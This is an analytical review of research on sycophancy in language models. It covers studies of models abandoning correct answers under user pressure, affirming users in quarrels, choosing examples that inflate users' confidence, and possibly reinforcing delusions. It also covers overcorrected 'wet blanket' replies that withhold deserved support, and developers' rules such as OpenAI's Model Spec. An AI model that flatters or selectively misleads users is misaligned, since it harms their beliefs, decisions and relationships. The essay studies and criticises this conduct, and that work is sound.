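Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would mostly have missed these errors. The exception was the smallest model, which lost almost 9 points on the knowledge test.

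The experiment suggests that raters could make a model less accurate without ever choosing a false answer over a true one. If they preferred warmer replies, training might increase both warmth and errors. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this, since they trained models on examples rather than preferences. As a remedy, they suggest training on examples of people who are both warm and honest, such as skilled therapists, but they have not shown that this works.

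### Whether sycophancy is only updating

A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be responding to evidence rather than flattering the user, because the user may be right. Suppose a model's answer has a 95% chance of being correct, and the only alternative is the one the user suggests. If the user is an independent source who is right 70% of the time, the odds for the model's answer fall from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1 by Bayes' rule. The model should be less confident but keep its answer. If the objection came instead from a reference book that is right 99% of the time, the odds would fall to about 1 to 5, and the model should switch.

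Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models agree with users' factual errors because in-context updating, a generally useful process, fails when a model gives the user's word too much weight. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a false claim attributed to the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source such as an expert. The models adopted the false answer far more often when it came from the credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

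The user had somewhat more influence than the neutral third party. But the models followed the user's mistake about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if they were trying to get the user's approval.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that contradicted their own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted users more, but it also ignored most correct suggestions. Warning models against deferring to users made them less responsive to credible sources too.

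In a further experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for a shared cause of sycophancy and willingness to accept corrections from reliable sources in two small models. They searched the models' billions of weights (adjustable numbers) for the 1,000 whose removal was predicted to reduce sycophancy most while leaving other abilities intact. Setting these weights to zero made the models less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

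This is good evidence that models do not adjust their answers to please whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence against the view that preference training causes them to agree with users. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's theory, training makes agreeing answers more probable, and the trained model can keep giving them when no user will see the result, even if it isn't trying to win approval. Preference training could therefore still be what led the model to give too much weight to the user's word.

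The habit may have begun before the ratings, though, because preference training can only reweight answers that a model might already have given. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) questions the usual explanation and tests for factual, political and social sycophancy across the stages of training. This is the right kind of comparison, because if a model already agreed with Smith 30% of the time before anyone had rated its answers, the raters would be responsible only for the increase.

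Uncertainty also explains part of the behaviour. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times, then had a user suggest a wrong alternative. When a model's answers had varied, it switched to the user's suggestion in 30% to 40% of cases on average, depending on the subject. When it had given the same answer every time, it still switched in 10% to 29% of cases. Guo and colleagues count only these latter switches as pure sycophancy. A model can be consistent without having good grounds for its answer, but a user's suggestion alone is seldom a good reason to abandon an answer it has given every time.

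These results make sycophancy harder to define. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less sound. By this definition, a chatbot is not sycophantic when it tells Smith that his situation must be frightening, or when it revises its answer after he supplies a new test result. It is sycophantic when it helps him plan next year's holiday as though he were going to be cured, even if every sentence about the holiday is accurate.

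In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to calling language models sycophantic, because a sycophant flatters people to gain something and a model has no interests to serve. They would call models complacent instead and hold their developers responsible. They are right about responsibility, and the experiment with the independent grader fits their view. But Li and colleagues define sycophancy without mentioning motives, so researchers can keep the familiar word without implying that a model has any.

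In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" or describing an imaginary user. They found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured how people perceived the behaviour. Naveed and Fain have since asked users whether a model seemed respectful and trustworthy, which is different from asking whether it seemed to flatter them.

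### How current models score

Early tests suggested that sycophancy would get worse as models grew. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). But in newer tests of 17 models, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that the rate at which they abandoned a position ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. Among the 12 models that also had a score on a public chatbot ranking, the more capable ones were less sycophantic.

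The best models still show sycophancy in more demanding tests. *FIGS* (2026) grades longer conversations from 1 to 4 and counts 2 or above as a failure. With ordinary instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64%. Many of these failures were mild. Fable 5.1 got the worst grade in 8% of its conversations, Gemini in 21% and GPT-6 Astra in 3%. These conversations were designed to test for sycophancy, so the rates in everyday use may be quite different.

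Instructions to be factual cut Fable 5.1's failure rate to 7%, but they also made models withhold support that users deserved. The rate of wrongly withheld support rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A third set of instructions, which *FIGS* tested on four models, kept this rate below 2% while still reducing sycophancy well below the ordinary level. For GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy was 8.2% with these instructions and 3.1% with the purely factual ones. Developers therefore face a trade-off between honesty and support, but better instructions can make it much smaller.

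Training seems to involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models with the same prompts through their chat apps and through the interfaces that other software uses, and found that sycophancy differed between the two. A score obtained through a software interface may therefore be a poor guide to what Smith would read in the app.

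## What agreeable systems do to their users, and what should limit them

Such scores measure how often a chatbot agrees with people, not what happens to them afterwards. Naveed and Fain found that a more agreeable model had little effect on the opinions of their 200 users, but those users were discussing subjects like the four-day week. People also ask chatbots about their quarrels, where the answer may affect whether somebody apologises.

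### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because readers had blamed the poster. They approved of 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Overall, the paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

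The Reddit figure depends on how the researchers chose the posts. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, so a model that disagreed with the readers for a good reason still counted as sycophantic. However, Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, registering their analyses in advance. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either defended them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with an agreeing or disapproving chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they were and how willing they were to make amends. The table compares those who received agreement with those who received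 disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

People rated the quality of the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the agreeing adviser more and said they were more likely to return to it.

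The first experiment helps answer a question that Naveed and Fain left open, whether users dislike disagreement or only a cold tone. Half of the replies were warm and half were neutral. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how highly they rated a reply, but agreement had a large effect on both. Warmth reduced the advantage of agreement on only one measure, trust in the adviser's integrity. Developers therefore have little reason to expect warm corrections to earn as much approval as warm agreement, at least for personal advice.

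In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Labeling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from flattery.

These comparisons have an important weakness because, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* points out, the researchers had instructed the comparison model to be critical. The results therefore show that agreement and criticism had different effects, but not how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval. A group that described a quarrel and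 received no reply would have helped separate the two effects.

It is also unclear who was to blame in the real quarrels. Some people who came away feeling more in the right may have been right, and so owed no apology. For the imagined disputes, readers had at least given a verdict. All the participants lived in the United States. They reported their intentions straight after reading or chatting, so nobody knows whether fewer of them actually made up with the other person. The messages participants wrote to the other person are closer to real conduct. In these, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

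### Certainty without new evidence

The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see the quarrel. An adviser can mislead through such omissions without saying anything false.

Political conversations seem to have similar effects. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Participants first stated their views and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes the study as showing that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. People also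 rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and better than average afterward. These higher ratings had no basis, since a short chat about gun control could not have made anyone more intelligent.

Naveed and Fain may have missed effects like these because they had only about 50 people per version of their model. But political opinions are a poor test of whether agreement leads people away from the truth, because a view about gun control can become more extreme without becoming less accurate.

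Batista and Griffiths approach that question mathematically. They show that a person who reasons perfectly will still become overconfident if a chatbot picks its examples to fit what she already thinks and she takes them for a fair sample. For example, a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that a new colleague dislikes her, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A hostile colleague would snub her in 80% of their dealings, and a friendly one in 20%. She tells a chatbot about her suspicion, and it helps her go back over the past month by picking incidents as though the colleague were hostile, so four out of five are snubs. Each snub multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each friendly incident divides them by 4. After five incidents, her odds are

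1.5 × 4³ = 96 to 1

so she is 99% sure that the colleague dislikes her. She would have reached the same figure if the colleague had been friendly. Had she known how the chatbot was choosing, she should have stayed at 60%.

If 100 women have the same doubts, and each suggests one possibility to the chatbot with the probability she gives it, about 60 will suggest that the colleague is hostile and 40 that he is friendly. Most will become nearly certain of whatever they suggested, but their average probability of hostility will still be 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. Where *d*₀ is a person's original evidence, *d*₁ is what the chatbot adds and *h* is any hypothesis, the average result is

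E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

As a group, the women have become much more certain but no better informed. Real people may be worse off, because they may all suggest whatever seems likeliest to them. In that case all 100 would mention hostility, and nearly all would become sure of it, whether or not it was true.

To test the analysis, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a guessing game. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked what rule the sequence followed. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". They stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence, for three rounds in all. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which does not. The results depended on how the chatbot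 chose its sequences:

| Sequences the chatbot supplied | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Numbers chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, yet became slightly more confident. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about which numbers to show, and 11.8% found the rule. The praise therefore does not seem to have been what kept people from finding the rule in this game.

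The evidence is weaker on some points. The difference in discovery rates between fitting and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, but even if a fifth of that group had dropped out and all of them would have failed, about 24% would have found the rule, still far above 5.9%. It is less clear why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. Training on approval may be the cause, but Batista and Griffiths also suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples of it.

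### Reports of reinforced delusions

Some press reports describe much more serious harm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an account of a user whose speculative late-night chat with a chatbot grew into an all-consuming story over several days, while the user slept and ate less and less. The user repeatedly asked for a sanity check, but the chatbot kept the story going. In other reported cases, people lost touch with reality and were hospitalized against their will or jailed.

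A chatbot's agreement could plausibly contribute to this. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even an ideal reasoner can spiral into delusion. A user suggests that he has found a secret pattern in stock prices, the chatbot agrees, he proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again, until he is almost certain of something false. The model shows that agreement could have this effect, but not that it did in any of the reported cases.

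There are other explanations for these cases. A person who is becoming manic sleeps little and talks a lot, so he may spend all night with a chatbot because he is already ill. Some cases would also occur by coincidence. If 100 million people used chatbots, and 20 in every 100,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, 20,000 users would fall ill each year. Many of their transcripts would show a chatbot agreeing with something delusional. The mathematical models also don't explain why a delusion persists once friends and doctors contradict it, since an ideal reasoner would take their evidence into account.

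A chatbot that did not start a delusion may still prolong it or delay treatment. Companies could investigate this when they release a less sycophantic model, by giving it to users in random order over several months. If users consented to the use of their medical records, researchers could compare psychiatric emergencies among those who already had the new model and those still waiting for it. The study would not require making any user's chatbot more sycophantic.

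### Accuracy as a limit on pleasing the user

The experiments on quarrels and guessing are reason enough to doubt that a chatbot should aim only to please, even without proof that chatbots cause delusions. One alternative is for developers to train a chatbot to give the answer users like best from among those that do not mislead them. A chatbot could then tell Smith kindly that his illness is not his fault, but could not tell him that chemotherapy may well cure him, even if he would like to hear it.

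A limit on false answers rules them out, however charming they are. If developers instead subtract 5 points for a false answer, it can make up the loss by being charming enough. The difference is smaller in practice, because developers must detect false answers to rule them out, and no detector is perfect.

The limit would also have to cover the selection of statements, not just each statement. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot supplied valid examples of the rule, so a check on each sequence would have found nothing wrong, but the selection misled people. Similarly, a chatbot that helps someone prepare for an argument with his sister might truthfully list five things she did wrong and leave out everything he did wrong. To judge such an answer, a rater would have to compare what the user is likely to believe after reading it with the facts.

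That comparison is hard for personal advice, because often nobody knows the facts. A chatbot that has heard only one side of a quarrel can't tell who was to blame, but it can point out that it has heard only one side, which may be what the user most needs to hear. An accuracy limit also doesn't settle how much a chatbot should volunteer. If Smith asks about the side effects of a drug, a rule against misleading him does not obviously require the chatbot to also tell him his chances of survival.

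### Long-run well-being as the aim

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained to improve users' lives over weeks or months, rather than to win their approval. Approval would remain the goal for tasks like coding and summarising, where a person can tell at once whether an answer is good. They think approval is a poor guide for personal advice, and cite a study in which people readily followed an AI's advice without becoming any better off.

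Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but hearing it for weeks can keep the user from looking honestly at the relationship. Raters who judge one reply at a time would miss this effect. The researchers suggest several ways to train on longer-term results. The cheapest is to reward features of a single reply that psychologists have linked to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective. Developers could also train a program to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive method is to ask users days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to favor whole conversations that led to less regret.

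What developers measure determines whether this target is independent of truth. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but people can score well on those while holding false beliefs. If a chatbot convinced Smith that he would be cured, and he died before learning that he wouldn't be, he would report no regret.

Waiting longer helps somewhat, because many mistakes are discovered or do damage in the meantime. The optimists whom de Meza and Dawson studied learned every year how their finances had turned out. But a mistake that is never discovered, such as a widow's false belief about her husband's last thoughts, will score as well after ten years as after ten minutes. A system trained to reduce regret might learn to prevent people from discovering their mistakes, for example by persuading a man who has ruined a friendship that it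 could never have lasted.

In addition to satisfaction, Anderson and colleagues consider long-term outcomes, including more accurate beliefs, and they want developers to train for truthfulness as a separate target. But if developers simply added the scores for comfort and accuracy together, a comforting falsehood could still outscore an honest answer. Suppose the falsehood improves a user's well-being by 10 points, the honest answer improves it by 7, and honesty earns a bonus of 2. The falsehood then scores 10 and the honest answer 9. A bonus of 4 would raise the honest answer to 11, but a still more comforting falsehood could score higher than that.

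But they also say that developers should set explicit bounds on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. If those bounds are firm, the proposal combines well-being as a goal with accuracy as a limit, which seems better than either alone. The limit prevents the system from using deception to improve well-being, and the goal gives it a reason to choose the accurate answer that will help. Someone who thinks knowing the truth is part of a good life would already count accuracy towards well-being, but would still need to measure it separately, because satisfaction surveys don't.

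A more familiar objection is that a company has no business deciding what is good for its customers. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, could leave it, and could pick the chatbot's role, such as a "concierge" that does what they ask or a "coach" that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that a company can still steer people by how it names and presents these options. The people who most need a coach may also never choose one. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the agreeing chatbots as "objective" or "honest", and someone who thinks she is already getting honest advice has little reason to look for it elsewhere.

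### What users can choose for themselves

If users may choose a coach, perhaps they may also choose a flatterer, and much of what people want from a flatterer involves no false belief. Smith can ask for a story in which he recovers, or talk for an evening about next summer as though he will be there, and enjoy it while knowing that he probably won't be. A poet can ask for encouragement to finish a draft before hearing what is wrong with it. A chatbot that refused these requests for the sake of accuracy would be wrongly treating fiction as deception. It could also agree not to mention survival statistics, since leaving them out need not imply that they are good.

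Suppose, though, that Smith asks the chatbot to tell him he will be cured whether or not it is true. If he remembers asking, he knows the chatbot would have said this anyway, so its words give him no evidence of a cure. They may still comfort him, just as a placebo can help a patient who knows it is one. If he forgets, he may come to believe them, but he is then no longer making an informed choice. An informed choice can therefore justify comfort much more easily than it can justify a false belief.

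He could avoid this by agreeing that the chatbot may sometimes lie to him without telling him when, as patients in a double-blind trial agree that they may receive a placebo. But he would then have reason to doubt any good news it gives him, even when it is true.

A user also cannot consent on behalf of other people. When a man asks a chatbot to take his side against his sister, the answer affects her too. In the experiments on quarrels, the other person missed out on an apology. The chatbot's accuracy about the sister therefore matters more than its frankness about the poem.

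### The rules developers have written

OpenAI's rules for its models contain elements of all these approaches. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The revised document has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model not to misstate its knowledge, actions or confidence. Supporting human agency means helping people understand their situation and decide for themselves, which a flattering answer can make harder even when the user enjoys it.

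The rule most relevant to flattery, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, is that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. On a plain reading, this would also rule out many white lies, such as praising a dull poem to spare the poet's feelings. Constantin adds that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where people need protection.

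*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its help, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to raise what the user might have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. If someone is about to send an angry email that he might regret on reflection, the model can help him think again but should not act as though he had already changed his mind. Anderson and colleagues recommend something similar, but they would also measure how things turned out.

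Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the constitution for Claude models, in which Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A model with an honest character might handle situations that no rule covers. But many people we consider honest tell white lies, so anyone who trains a model this way still has to decide whether to hold it to a stricter standard.

Written rules do not guarantee honest models. OpenAI expanded its Model Spec in February 2025, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. Two months later it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. *SpecEval* (2025) cites that update as an example of models behaving differently from what their developers specify. Compliance seems to have improved since then. In OpenAI's own tests, run before the latest revision of the Spec, its later GPT-5 models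 scored in the mid-to-high 80s for following the Spec as a whole, and the company reported progress on honesty in particular. It concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current version.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. Smith's request for help planning next year would make a better example. A model that followed OpenAI's reasoning could ask him what he has heard from his doctors and how much he wants to discuss. If he said he knew the outlook and still wanted to plan the holiday, the model could help him choose a house by the sea and suggest one with free cancellation.
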